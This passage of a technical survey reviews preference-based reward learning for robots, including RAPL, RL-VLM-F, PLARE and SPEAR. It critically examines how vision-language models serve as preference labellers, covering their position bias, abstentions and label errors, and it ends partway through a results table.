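The paper's main claim, a fivefold reduction in human labels, comes from comparing RAPL's 20 rankings with the 100 used directly. The mean scores are equal, but RAPL did worse on the fork, and a difference of 0.1 on one task is only one or two attempts out of 15. Tian and colleagues did not try using fewer than 100 rankings directly, so the true reduction could be smaller. The comparison with standard preference learning is more convincing, because 60 rankings still gave a lower mean than RAPL got from 20. On the bag, though, an encoder trained only on the order of events in demonstrations scored 0.6 without any rankings.

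A real user presumably made some mistakes, so RAPL can tolerate at least this user's errors. Tian and colleagues did not report repeating any questions or adding wrong rankings, so the number of mistakes is unknown. The same user ranked the videos and judged the results, so the study provides little evidence about raters with different standards.

### Comparing runs one criterion at a time

Even careful raters can give inconsistent answers when asked only which run is better. Suppose one robot serves toast with a spatula but drops it, while another delivers it safely with bare gripper fingers. The better run depends on how much hygiene matters, and a rater may weigh hygiene differently from one pair to the next. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, have people compare the two runs separately on each criterion, such as speed, hygiene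 or care.

A single reward model, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, learns from all these answers. It receives the criterion as a question alongside frames from the run. Bradley-Terry applies to each criterion separately. The policy trains on all the recorded runs, good and bad, with each run's scores written into its instructions. At test time, a user asks for high scores on the criteria that matter.

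On four tasks with a physical robot, raters compared 239 to 325 pairs of runs per task. In the toast task, they wrote their own criteria, using 41 different labels, and made more than 1,400 separate judgments on 295 pairs. One baseline used the same number of pairs but asked only which run was better overall. Another asked the same question but collected roughly as many judgments as the new method received, except on folding shorts, where collecting that many would have cost too much.

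| Method | Table setting | Toast | Shorts | Cube in bowl | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate criteria | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |
| Overall preference, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall preference, more judgments | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Imitating demonstrations and successful runs | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |

Collecting several times as many overall preferences raised the mean by only one point, so the new method's advantage does not come from having more labels. Each of its judgments was about 1.85 times faster to collect than an overall choice, because raters give several answers each time they view a pair. At about five judgments per pair, a pair takes roughly 2.7 times as long as a single overall choice, so the new method used less rating time than the baseline with the extra preferences.

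This still requires far more labels than RAPL's 20 rankings, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. It also does not seem to help on every task. In a simulated task of placing two objects in order, policies trained with separate criteria succeeded 84% of the time and those trained with overall preferences 79%, a difference well within the uncertainty. When Torne and colleagues averaged the separate scores into one number and used it to weight the training runs, success fell to 18%. Much of the benefit therefore depends on how the policy uses the scores.

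Rating each criterion separately can reduce inconsistency caused by conflicting priorities, but it does not prevent careless answers. Raters could call two runs equal on a criterion, and training ignored those answers, so fewer of the labels used were forced guesses. Torne and colleagues did not measure how often raters contradicted themselves or test the method with deliberately wrong labels.

### How rater errors reach the features

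Adapting an encoder lets the rater's mistakes affect its features, but RAPL's loss makes some mistakes more harmful than others. Suppose three videos have true scores of 10, 6 and 0, and the encoder correctly places them at those positions on a line. RAPL requires the first-ranked video to be closer to the second than to the third. The correct ranking meets that requirement, since the first video is 4 away from the second and 10 away from the third.

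If the rater swaps the two worst videos, training pulls the worst one towards the best and damages the features. If the rater swaps the two best, the requirement still holds, because the video scored 6 is closer to 10 than to 0. A fully reversed ranking does no harm either, because 0 is closer to 6 than to 10, but it would give standard preference learning three wrong pairwise labels. RAPL infers which behaviour is good from the preferred videos, so a mistake in choosing those would be much more serious.

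A damaged encoder affects every distance computed afterwards. In the experiment with the physical robot, one wrong ranking would have been 5% of the human data, and it could have affected all 200 automatic rankings. With frozen features, the same mistake would change only the head, which is easy to discard and refit.

Errors can still spread when the features are frozen. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) embed whole clips with a frozen video model, then use optimal transport to match unlabelled clips to labelled ones and copy the labels across. On a physical robot, spreading five human labels across 2,000 pairs raised success at lifting a banana from five attempts in ten to eight. Ten labels raised success at opening a drawer from five to seven. One wrong label among the five for the banana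 task would have been 20% of the human data. The method discards the least certain automatic labels, but it would keep a confident match to a wrong label. Luu and colleagues also warn that biases in the video model may pass into the reward.

These results complicate the case for adapting features. R3M failed in RAPL's simulated tests, but Luu and colleagues found that frozen video models, which capture movement across frames, generally worked better than R3M and other image models. They also fitted a reward to thousands of automatically labelled pairs instead of using distances between features. Their physical tasks depended on whether the robot succeeded, whereas RAPL's depended on details such as where it held a cup. When success is plainly visible, frozen video features seem the better starting point, because a few labels were enough and a bad label cannot corrupt the features. Adaptation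 is easier to justify when the features capture little of what the user cares about. Even then, it would be worth repeating some of the rankings to check that the rater is consistent.

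## A VLM in place of the rater: RL-VLM-F

RAPL still needs a person to rank videos, though only 20 sets of them. In RL-VLM-F (Wang et al., 2024), a person only writes a short description of the goal, such as "to open the drawer", and a general-purpose VLM supplies every preference label. Earlier systems used a language model to compare written descriptions of two game states, which requires a program that knows the exact state and can put it into words. This is hard to do for an object like a crumpled cloth. A VLM can compare the images directly. Most later work on VLM labels builds on RL-VLM-F or uses it as a baseline.

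### The algorithm

RL-VLM-F keeps PEBBLE's training loop and replaces the rater:

1. The policy acts, and the system saves an image of each step.
2. Every few thousand steps, the system draws pairs of saved images at random, without looking for informative ones.
3. A first prompt shows the VLM both images and the goal. It asks what each image shows and whether they differ in how well they achieve the goal. The VLM answers in free text.
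4. A second prompt repeats the questions along with that answer and asks for a single number: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, and −1 if the text is unsure or finds no difference.
5. The system discards the pairs labelled −1 and fits the reward model to the rest with the cross-entropy loss.
6. The reward model rescores all the stored experience, and the policy continues training.

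The prompts differ between tasks only in the description of the goal. The second prompt contains no images, so a language model could answer it. Wang and colleagues tried asking for the label in a single prompt, which would halve the number of calls, but success fell on three of the four tasks they tested.

| Task | Pairs per session | Steps between sessions | Maximum pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each Meta-World task | 40 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
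| Balancing a pole | 50 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Straightening a rope, carrying water | 100 | 5,000 | 12,000 |
| Folding a cloth | 50 | 1,000 | 500 |

At 40 pairs every 4,000 steps, the Meta-World budget of 20,000 labels lasts two million steps, so a shorter run uses fewer. Even so, the full budget is close to the smaller of PEBBLE's budgets for the harder Meta-World tasks, 25,000 labels. RL-VLM-F therefore saves human labels without reducing the number of labels the reward model needs. A person would take roughly 20 hours to provide 20,000 labels at the pace of the 2017 backflip experiment. The reward model for the Meta-World tasks is a small four-layer image network with no pretrained features, so combining VLM labels with better features might reduce the number of labels needed.

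One detail of the reward model limits the damage from wrong labels. Its output always lies between −1 and 1, so the scores of two images can differ by at most 2, and the predicted preference can never exceed

$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+e^{-1}} \approx 0.88.$$

The model assigns at least a 12% chance to the opposite label, even when one side of the pair is clearly better. Christiano and colleagues built in a similar allowance of 5%. The 12% limit comes from the bounded output, which Wang and colleagues took from PEBBLE. The limit is much looser in PEBBLE because scores are summed over a whole clip.

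### Seven tasks, and one where the VLM beat the simulator

Wang and colleagues tested the methods on seven tasks. One was balancing a pole on a cart, three came from Meta-World (opening a drawer, pushing a football into a goal and sweeping a cube into a hole), and three involved soft or liquid materials (folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water without spilling it). They trained each method five times per task. Gemini-Pro supplied the labels for six tasks. It did badly on cloth folding, so they used GPT-4V for that task, where a usage quota limited them to 500 labelled pairs.

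The main comparison was with labels from a scripted teacher that applied each benchmark's own reward. RL-VLM-F matched or beat the scripted teacher on every task except folding the cloth. On most tasks, the final policy did as well as one trained directly on the hand-written reward. On all seven tasks, RL-VLM-F outperformed every other method that used only images and a description of the goal, including those that based the reward on similarity to that description.

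Although the VLM makes mistakes, it beat the scripted teacher at sweeping the cube. The hand-written reward for that task includes a bonus for grasping the cube, although the robot can push it into the hole without grasping it. Wang and colleagues suspect that this bonus misled the scripted teacher. The VLM's instruction, "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole", omits grasping. It also specifies the quantity to minimise, so the person who wrote it did a little reward design.

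The explanation is plausible but untested. A scripted teacher that labelled pairs by the cube's distance from the hole would show whether the grasping bonus was the cause. Another possible cause is that Wang and colleagues removed the robot from the images, so a reward model trained on them could not detect whether the gripper held the cube. If the scripted teacher's reward model used the same images, labels that depended on grasping would have looked like noise. Either way, the result is better evidence about the hand-written reward than about the VLM's accuracy. It also complicates measuring that accuracy, because the simulator's reward determined which answers counted as correct, and a VLM that rightly ignored grasping would have scored lower.

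### Why comparisons beat scores

Wang and colleagues also asked the same VLM to give single images a score from 0 to 1, where 1 meant the robot had achieved the goal. They used the same number of queries and trained a network to predict the scores. This method did worse than comparisons on all seven tasks.

In the drawer task, the trained network's score stayed at zero throughout a recording of an expert opening the drawer. Wang and colleagues think that most of the VLM's scores during training were 0, so the network could keep its error low by always predicting 0. An untrained policy rarely moves the drawer far, and 0 is a reasonable score for a drawer that is open by a centimetre, but the policy needs to learn that this is better than a closed drawer. Comparing the two can teach it this, if the VLM detects the difference.

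The imbalance makes each score less informative. For a rough estimate, suppose 98% of the scores are 0 and 2% are 1. A score then carries at most 0.14 bits of information on average, even if the VLM never makes a mistake. A comparison with two equally likely answers carries 0.19 bits, even if a random quarter of the answers are wrong. Discarding ties reduces this advantage, and in this example it would disappear if the VLM called a quarter of the pairs ties.

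The problem may lie less in absolute judgments than in how the reward model learns from them. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked a VLM to rate behaviour on a short scale, such as bad, average or good. With ordinary training, they had the same problem on the drawer task. Most ratings were "bad", many training batches contained only one kind of rating, and the reward model learned to predict "bad" for everything.

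ERL-VLM includes examples of every rating in each training batch and gives extra weight to the rare ratings. It also replaces the cross-entropy loss with the mean absolute error, which limits how much one wrong label can add to the loss. If the reward model gives the labelled rating a probability of 1%, the cross-entropy loss is 4.6 and keeps growing as the probability falls, while the absolute error is 1.98 and cannot exceed 2.

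With 10,000 queries per Meta-World task for each method, ERL-VLM roughly matched RL-VLM-F at opening the drawer and did better at sweeping and football. In a simulated kitchen with 20 tasks and about 75 queries per task, RL-VLM-F learned almost nothing, while ERL-VLM learned useful policies. These results come from only three runs per method. ERL-VLM's rating scale had to be coarse. Two levels worked best for sweeping and three for the drawer, and four levels made both worse, probably because the VLM used them inconsistently.

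So the original finding that comparisons beat scores applies to fine-grained scores and plain regression. Comparisons need less care because randomly ordered pairs give balanced answers automatically. Training on ratings can get more out of each query if it corrects for their imbalance.

### Which pairs the VLM gets wrong

Wang and colleagues checked the VLM's labels against the simulator's reward and sorted the pairs into ten groups by the gap in task progress, such as how much further open one drawer was than the other. As the gap grew, the share of correct labels generally rose, and the shares of wrong labels and ties fell. The trend was clearest in the pole, drawer and football tasks. On every task, the VLM gave more correct labels than wrong ones.

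These errors are feature-dependent noise, since they fall mostly on pairs that look alike. They should preserve the reward's overall trend but obscure small changes, and the learned rewards were consistent with this. During an expert run, they tracked the task's progress better than the VLM's scores did, but they were noisy and had many local peaks. At such a peak, any small move lowers the robot's reward, even if it helps with the task. The reward was still highest when the task was most complete for the drawer and the football, but not for sweeping, even though that was the task where VLM labels outperformed the scripted ones.

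Random pairs are probably hardest for the VLM to compare early in training, when the saved images show little progress and many look alike. Later images cover more of the task, so large differences in progress between paired images become more common.

Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback*, tested how much it matters which labels are wrong. They took labels from the simulator's reward and flipped some of them, either at random or more often when the two states were close. Their policies learned only from stored data, which is called offline reinforcement learning.

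With data from random actions, the policy opened the drawer 99% of the time when a random 25% of the labels were wrong, but never when the wrong labels were concentrated on close pairs. Where the errors fell made little difference in rope straightening, with a return of 18.1 for the random 25% and 17.6 for the concentrated errors. Venkataraman and colleagues did not report what share of labels the concentrated rule flipped, so the policy may have failed to open the drawer because more labels were wrong, not because the errors fell on close pairs. The drawer result also calls for caution because the policy still opened the drawer 51% of the time when half the labels were flipped at random, which left them with no information.

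Smaller VLMs can make a different kind of error. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* tests Ovis2, a 16-billion-parameter VLM, on every pair from 100 images per Meta-World task, with each pair shown in both orders.

| Task | Correct labels, ties excluded | Share of answers favouring the second image |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button | 59% | 81% |
| Opening a window | 55% | 94% |
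| Opening a door | 49% | 89% |
| Opening a drawer | 48% | 93% |

A preference for the second image does limited harm because the pairs come in random order. A label based only on position is right half the time, whatever the images show. If a VLM answered by position on 80% of pairs and correctly on the other 20%, its labels would be 60% correct and the errors would be uniform noise. The reward model would learn smaller differences in reward between images but should still order them correctly, given enough labels.

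Accuracy alone did not predict how useful the labels were. In a version of RL-VLM-F that added the learned reward to the simulator's success signal, the reward helped with the window task at 55% label accuracy but interfered with learning to press the button at 59%. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* instead uses the learned score for potential-based shaping, as Krack and colleagues did, so wrong labels can slow learning without changing which policy is best. This did at least as well as the success signal alone on all the tasks tested, but it needs that signal, which RL-VLM-F was designed to do without.

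### What made the tests easier

In the original experiments, the policy received state readings, and only the reward model and the VLM used images. The results therefore show that VLM labels can produce a useful reward, but not that a robot could learn the tasks from a camera alone.

In the Meta-World images, Wang and colleagues made the robot invisible so that the VLM would focus on the object. For real robots, they suggest editing the arm out of the images. They also moved the camera to put the object near the centre and started the gripper close to it. The starting position probably matters a good deal, because with the arm invisible, all images taken before the drawer moves look the same, and the labels can't be used to reward the robot for reaching towards the handle. Starting nearby shortens the stage in which the robot gets no guidance.

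The simulation also made the soft-material tasks easier. It began with the corner of the cloth and both ends of the rope already held, and it let the glass move only along a line. The method assumes that images can show how well the robot is doing, and in these tests a single image had to show this. A still image cannot show whether a robot is moving too fast or which of two steps it did first.

Later reruns with newer VLMs have had mixed results. In *SPEAR*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured 34% success at opening a drawer. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) measured 92% on the same task with the arm still transparent, but only 39% at closing a door.

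Venkataraman and colleagues applied the method outside simulation, training a robot to pull a sleeve up a person's arm. GPT-4o labelled 4,000 pairs of images from 485 recordings of an earlier study with human participants, including failed attempts. The reward model and policy then learned from 3D point clouds of the same moments, because a label stays valid for another view of the same scene.

On a mannequin, the policy trained on VLM labels and a policy trained to imitate the recordings each covered about 90% of the arm. When a robot arm in an unfamiliar pose replaced the mannequin, the policy trained on VLM labels covered 83% and the imitating policy 32%. Each figure is an average over 15 trials, five with each of three garments.

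The labels may not account for all of that gap. In their simulated tests, Venkataraman and colleagues included a control that gave every moment the same reward. With data from random actions, VLM labels raised success at opening the drawer from the control's 19% to 91%. With data from a partly trained policy, the two scored 85% and 84%. The dressing recordings came from a trained policy, and the physical experiment had no constant-reward control.

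GPT-4o also made new mistakes on real images. It sometimes missed that the robot was holding the garment and assumed that the person was already dressed. Once it described a hanger that was not there. Early in a recording, the cloth had often moved too little for the VLM to judge progress. Venkataraman and colleagues dealt with some of these errors by comparing only frames that were at least a set time apart.

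### Skipping the reward model: PLARE

If a VLM has already labelled a fixed set of recordings, a policy can learn from the labels directly. PLARE, which Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, does this with an existing method called contrastive preference learning. The VLM compares two clips, seeing the first, middle and last frame of each. PLARE then replaces the summed reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with a sum that depends on how likely the policy is to take the actions in the clip:

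$$S = \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{S_A}}{e^{S_A} + e^{\lambda S_B}}.$$

Here $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action, $\gamma$ is the discount, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are constants. Training makes the actions in the preferred clip more likely relative to those in the other clip. Training without a reward model removes that model as a source of error, but a wrong label now affects the policy directly. A robot that kept practising would also need new labels, because there is no reward model to score its new behaviour.

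Luu and colleagues tested PLARE on 2,500 recorded episodes per Meta-World task, about half of them successful. Gemini labelled 10,000 pairs per task, which took about ten hours, and RL-VLM-F learned from the same labels. All the policies received state readings. The table shows success rates in percent, with label accuracy in the last row.

| Method | Drawer | Sweeping | Plate | Door | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
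| Imitating the recordings | 62 | 49 | 39 | 58 | 52 |
| RL-VLM-F | 67 | 65 | 49 | 65 | 62 |
| PLARE | 85 | 66 | 59 | 71 | 70 |
| Same method as PLARE, true labels | 87 | 84 | 57 | 85 | 78 |
| VLM labels that were correct | 70 | 69 | 81 | 70 | 73 |

Luu and colleagues gave PLARE a small advantage by choosing the best setting for each task of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. If they had used any one setting for all four tasks, PLARE's mean would have been between 65% and 69%, still above RL-VLM-F's 62%. RL-VLM-F was designed for a robot that keeps practising, and Luu and colleagues suggest that its reward model needed more tuning for recorded data.

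Wrong labels lowered success much more on some tasks than on others, even at nearly the same error rate. About 30% of the labels were wrong for the drawer, the door and sweeping. Compared with true labels, these errors lowered success by 2 percentage points on the drawer, 14 on the door and 18 on sweeping. The effect presumably depends on which pairs the VLM got wrong, which the error rate does not measure. Training on ties as equal preferences, instead of discarding them, lowered success on all four tasks.

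The physical test used a Sawyer arm, which had to lift a banana from a plate and open a drawer. Luu and colleagues recorded 100 episodes by remote control, about 60% of them successful, and Gemini labelled 1,000 pairs. The policy received camera images encoded by a frozen R3M model and nine readings of the arm's position, speed and gripper, but no readings of the banana's or the drawer's position. PLARE had the highest success rate on both tasks. RL-VLM-F also learned both, whereas a reward based on CLIP failed completely. Each method had only ten trials, so the evidence that the CLIP reward failed is stronger than the evidence that PLARE is better than RL-VLM-F.

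## Choosing which pairs a VLM can judge: SPEAR

RL-VLM-F picks pairs at random and discards those the VLM cannot judge. When Wu and colleagues reran it on the drawer task, the VLM abstained on 55.5% of the pairs, and each query took about 30 seconds. Their system, SPEAR, published in October 2026, estimates before each query whether the VLM can judge the pair. It also begins the robot's training with a reward that a VLM writes as a short program, so that early images show enough progress to compare.

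### Predicting whether the VLM will answer

SPEAR collects 40 comparisons of single images after every 10,000 steps of practice. It chooses them in four steps:

1. The VLM's own image encoder turns both images of a candidate pair into embeddings, and SPEAR measures how far these differ.
2. A second set of features compares the images patch by patch, because an embedding of the whole image can miss a gripper that is slightly open in one image and closed in the other.
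3. A small network estimates from these features the probability that the VLM will answer. It trains on the VLM's earlier answers and abstentions, and keeps training as the robot reaches new situations.
4. SPEAR multiplies this probability by the information it expects from a label. It favours pairs with high products, but spreads its choices to avoid 40 near-copies of one pair.

The expected information comes from disagreement between reward models. If $p_i$ is the preference that model $i$ predicts, $\bar p$ is the average prediction and $H$ is entropy in bits, the score of a pair is

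$$P(\text{answer}) \times \big(H(\bar p) - \text{average of } H(p_i)\big).$$

Suppose three reward models give image A a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being the better image in a pair. The average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while the entropies of the three predictions average 0.65 bits. A label should therefore supply the difference, about 0.35 bits. If the VLM has only a 20% chance of answering, the pair scores 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07. A pair that would supply 0.15 bits but has a 90% chance of an answer scores 0.14, so it is the better use of a query.

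This product equals the expected value only if every answer is correct. SPEAR does not account separately for wrong answers, so it depends on the VLM being more accurate on the pairs it is likely to answer.

### Two faults in the prompt

Wu and colleagues began with the RL-VLM-F prompt, which shows the VLM both images together. They found that the VLM's choice depended on the order of the images, and that it often favoured the second. The VLM also mixed the images up, describing something in one that was visible only in the other.

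Other tests have found the same dependence on order. *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that one model's accuracy on a benchmark ranged from 30% to 38% when the images were shuffled. The favoured position varies. Ovis2 mostly chose the second image, whereas *R2S-Eval* (2026) found a slight preference for the first of two robot videos when they were nearly tied. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several VLMs on 100 pairs per task, with the first image correct in half the pairs and the second in the other half. Gemini-2.0-Flash labelled 84% to 87% of the pairs correctly on three Meta-World tasks. InternVL2.5-8B and Gemma-3-12B scored exactly 50% on all three, the score a model would get by always choosing the same position.

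Random ordering turns this bias into noise, and asking about each pair in both orders can remove some of that noise. In the earlier example, where a VLM answers 80% of pairs by position and the rest correctly, a label carries at most 0.03 bits. Asked in both orders, that VLM contradicts itself on exactly the pairs it answers by position. Discarding those leaves correct labels on a fifth of the pairs, or 0.1 bits per query, since each pair takes two queries. Real VLMs don't divide pairs this cleanly, and Wu and colleagues chose a different remedy.

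The mixing of images has a separate cause. *Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in Multi-Image Understanding with Large Vision-Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested VLMs with three captions: one for the target image, one for another image and one merging the two. When given only the target image, the models favoured the correct caption. When given both images, a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, rated the three captions about equally. The problem persisted to varying degrees in larger models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, which SPEAR uses on a physical robot. A method designed to correct position bias did not reliably help.

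SPEAR prompts the VLM to analyse each candidate separately, then compare the two, and to abstain when the evidence is weak. Wu and colleagues report that tasks that had failed with the original prompt became learnable with this one, but they don't give the original prompt's label accuracy, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

Describing images separately can also lose information. When Park and colleagues had models answer for each image alone and then combine the answers, accuracy on a general benchmark fell from 42% to 36% for InternVL3-8B and from 51% to 38% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The risk is probably smaller for a robot task, where the description can be limited to one thing, such as how far the drawer is open. But two drawers open by different amounts may both be described as "slightly open", and the VLM then can't tell from the descriptions which is open further.

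### Accuracy by visible difference

Wu and colleagues used the new prompt to test five open-weight VLMs with 8 to 78 billion parameters. They took pairs of images from demonstrations of four Meta-World tasks and used the number of frames between the two images to measure how different they looked. The last two columns below are derived from the two before them.

| Frames apart | Abstained | Correct when answering | Correct labels per 100 pairs | Wrong labels per 100 pairs |
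|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% | 15 | 9 |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% | 25 | 4 |
| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% | 32 | 1 |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% | 51 | under 1 |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% | 71 | under 1 |

VLMs abstain less often and make fewer errors as the images in a pair grow further apart, so predicting abstention also helps the robot avoid wrong labels. Abstention alone is a weak filter for the closest pairs, because the VLMs abstained on three quarters of them and still got more than a third of the rest wrong.

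At 11 to 20 frames, the VLMs seem to abstain too often. They were almost always right when they answered, but answered only a third of the time. Some of these abstentions may be justified, because early in a demonstration the arm is still approaching and the drawer is closed in both frames. Others probably result from the instruction to be conservative. Wu and colleagues also tried a less conservative prompt but published no accuracy figures for it, so it is hard to tell how many correct labels are lost because of that instruction.

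These figures are probably optimistic for a learning robot. A demonstration moves steadily towards the goal, whereas an untrained policy produces images in which little has changed or several things have changed at once. The last two rows also cover only three and two tasks, respectively.

### Why perfect labels came last

In the main experiment, each method trained on six Meta-World tasks for about a million steps, with five runs per task. RL-VLM-F and SPEAR took their labels from InternVL3-78B, while PEBBLE took its labels from a scripted teacher. Text2Reward trained directly on a reward program written by a VLM. The table gives success rates in percent over the last tenth of training.

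| Task | PEBBLE, scripted teacher | Text2Reward | RL-VLM-F | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 10.0 | 34.8 | 33.9 | 86.4 |
| Closing a drawer | 88.1 | 95.8 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| Pressing a button | 41.2 | 53.7 | 17.9 | 67.0 |
| Football | 91.0 | 8.9 | 75.4 | 95.1 |
| Closing a door | 73.0 | 99.8 | 95.7 | 100.0 |
| Opening a window | 5.3 | 87.7 | 69.2 | 84.9 |
| Mean | 51.4 | 63.4 | 65.1 | 88.9 |

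Oddly, PEBBLE, the only method with perfect labels, did worse than both methods with VLM labels. Most of the gap between PEBBLE and RL-VLM-F comes from one task, opening the window. Without that task, PEBBLE averages 61% and RL-VLM-F 64%, and PEBBLE did better on football and the button.

Besides using different labels, PEBBLE chose pairs whose predicted preference was closest to even, while RL-VLM-F chose pairs at random. Near-even pairs often differ very little. A scripted teacher labels them anyway, even when the difference isn't visible in the images, and those labels are effectively random to a reward model that receives only images. A VLM that abstains on these pairs keeps them out of the data. PEBBLE was also short of labels. Forty comparisons every 10,000 steps come to 4,000 over a million steps, whereas Lee and colleagues had allowed at least 25,000 for opening the drawer, with state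 readings instead of images.

The benchmark's reward may also have been a poor guide, as Wang and colleagues suspected in the sweeping task. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* used a simulated labeller that judged pairs from a door-opening task first by the object's distance from its goal, and only then by the gripper's distance from the object. More accurate labels from this labeller generally led to faster learning. PEBBLE's low score is therefore weak evidence against accurate labels, and better evidence that labels should be based on what the task requires and the information in the reward model's input.

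RL-VLM-F's score on the drawer task is also low. Chen and colleagues measured 100% success for it on the same task with Gemini-2.0-Flash as the labeller, though they counted only the best checkpoint of each run and tested it on five attempts. Katkuri and colleagues needed only 728 comparisons to reach their 92%. They used GPT-5.6 Luna as the labeller, focused the camera on the object, and prompted the model to pick the drawer that was "visibly farther open". Wu and colleagues used a different VLM and, over a million steps, fewer than half as many comparisons as the original schedule. It is also unclear whether their rerun kept the original prompt, which they had found faulty. SPEAR's lead of almost 24 points may therefore be smaller with a better labeller.

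### What the choice of pairs contributes

Unlike RL-VLM-F, SPEAR also receives the VLM-written reward program at the start. The program can use only quantities that a real robot could measure, such as distances between objects. SPEAR stops using the program once the return it measures stops improving. Text2Reward, which uses such a program on its own, slightly outperformed SPEAR on the window task.

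One comparison omits the program and uses the real VLM. SPEAR needed 960 queries to reach 30% success at opening the drawer, 41% fewer than the 1,640 RL-VLM-F needed. The VLM answered 676 of SPEAR's queries and 729 of RL-VLM-F's, so SPEAR had only 7% fewer usable labels. At RL-VLM-F's answer rate, getting 676 labels would have taken about 1,520 queries. Fewer abstentions therefore account for roughly 560 of the 680 queries saved, and more useful labels account for the other 120.

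Training with SPEAR took 9.1 hours instead of 13.6. Most of that time was spent waiting for the VLM, and retraining the predictor added about 45 minutes. A faster VLM, or one that abstains less, would reduce the benefit. The comparison covers only one task and one modest level of success, and Wu and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between runs.

The other ablations used a simulated labeller instead of the VLM, because real queries would have taken too long. The labeller abstains and makes mistakes at rates fitted to the five VLMs, using the gap in the simulator's reward as a proxy for visible difference. The table gives success rates in percent, and its first four rows are from the drawer task.

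| What varied | Setting | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of pairs | Random | 1.1 | 14.0 |
| | Expected information only | 3.3 | 21.0 |
| | Chance of an answer only | 21.9 | 69.7 |
| | Both | 58.4 | 80.7 |
| Exploration | Neither addition | 1.7 | 24.8 |
| | Random bursts | 26.1 | 73.6 |
| | VLM-written reward | 39.8 | 67.0 |
| | Both | 92.7 | 88.3 |

Choosing answerable pairs made by far the biggest difference in the first group. Choosing pairs by expected information added little without it, since the labeller often cannot judge the pairs on which reward models disagree. Results with the simulated labeller probably overstate the benefit of choosing answerable pairs. This labeller abstains based on the gap in true reward, so choosing pairs it can answer also means choosing pairs that differ in true reward. A real VLM may abstain because the arm hides the handle, or answer confidently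 because something irrelevant has moved.

The "random bursts" replace the learned policy with a random one for part of an episode, less often as training goes on. By the end of training, they had helped about as much as the VLM-written reward, which mainly sped up the first half. Both groups seem to include the full system, yet halfway through training it had reached 58% in one and 93% in the other. Either the settings differed or results vary a lot between runs, so only the large differences in the table mean much.

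### On a physical robot

Wu and colleagues also trained one arm of a Mobile ALOHA robot from scratch on three tasks, without simulation. Qwen3-VL-8B ran on a local workstation and labelled 20 pairs after every ten episodes.

| Task | Steps | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 18,200 | 720 |
| Opening a window | 16,600 | 660 |
| Pushing a ball | 12,600 | 500 |

No person rated any behaviour, but someone had to put the object back after every 50-step episode, about 364 times for the drawer. At roughly one second per step, plus a pause between episodes, the drawer task took at least five and a half hours of practice. A person could have answered 720 comparisons in less time, so the VLM spared people the less laborious part of the work.

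Wu and colleagues report that the policies converged, but give no success rates and no results for any other method on the robot. They also had to restrict the arm's workspace and add a penalty for pushing against obstacles, because the arm sometimes pressed too hard on the handle during early exploration. Convergence with this labeller is still encouraging, since Katkuri and colleagues got no successful policy from Qwen3-VL-8B in preliminary simulated tests. The two set-ups used different prompts, tasks and choices of pairs, and any of these could explain the different outcomes.

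### Ratings and ranked lists

Another system, ERL-VLM, asks the VLM to rate one clip at a time instead of comparing two. The VLM therefore cannot favour a clip because of its position or mix up two candidates, and every query produces a label. The ratings still contain errors. Luu and colleagues had Gemini rate the images of successful demonstrations ten times and compared the ratings with actual success or failure. Gemini was right 90% of the time for sweeping but only about 65% of the time for the drawer and football tasks. Identical images sometimes got different ratings even with random sampling switched off.

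Of ERL-VLM's changes, training on the mean absolute error helped most, but the same loss barely improved RL-VLM-F. Luu and colleagues infer that ambiguous pairs hinder pairwise learning more than wrong labels do, which fits the case for SPEAR. Another possible reason is that RL-VLM-F's bounded scores already limit the effect of wrong labels, so the new loss could add little. The bounds keep each predicted preference below 88%, so the loss on a wrong label is at most 2.1 with cross-entropy, compared with 1.8 with the absolute error.

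*TrustRoboReward* (2026) reports that pairwise comparisons of robot videos match human judgments better than ratings do, and that a model's ratings often contradict its own comparisons. It therefore uses the comparisons to correct the ratings before training.

Katkuri and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna to rank three, four or five images at once. A ranking of five implies ten pairwise preferences, so it looks like a cheap way to get more labels. They trained the reward model with the Plackett-Luce formula, which treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining image. For the ranking A, B, C with scores $r_A$, $r_B$ and $r_C$, the probability is

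$$\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}} \times \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}}.$$

With two images, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Each method compared four pairs or lists after every 500 steps. Only RL-VLM-F let the VLM abstain, and the other methods required a complete ranking even when the differences were subtle. Success rates are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Question | Opening a drawer | Closing a door | Pressing a button |
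|---|---|---|---|
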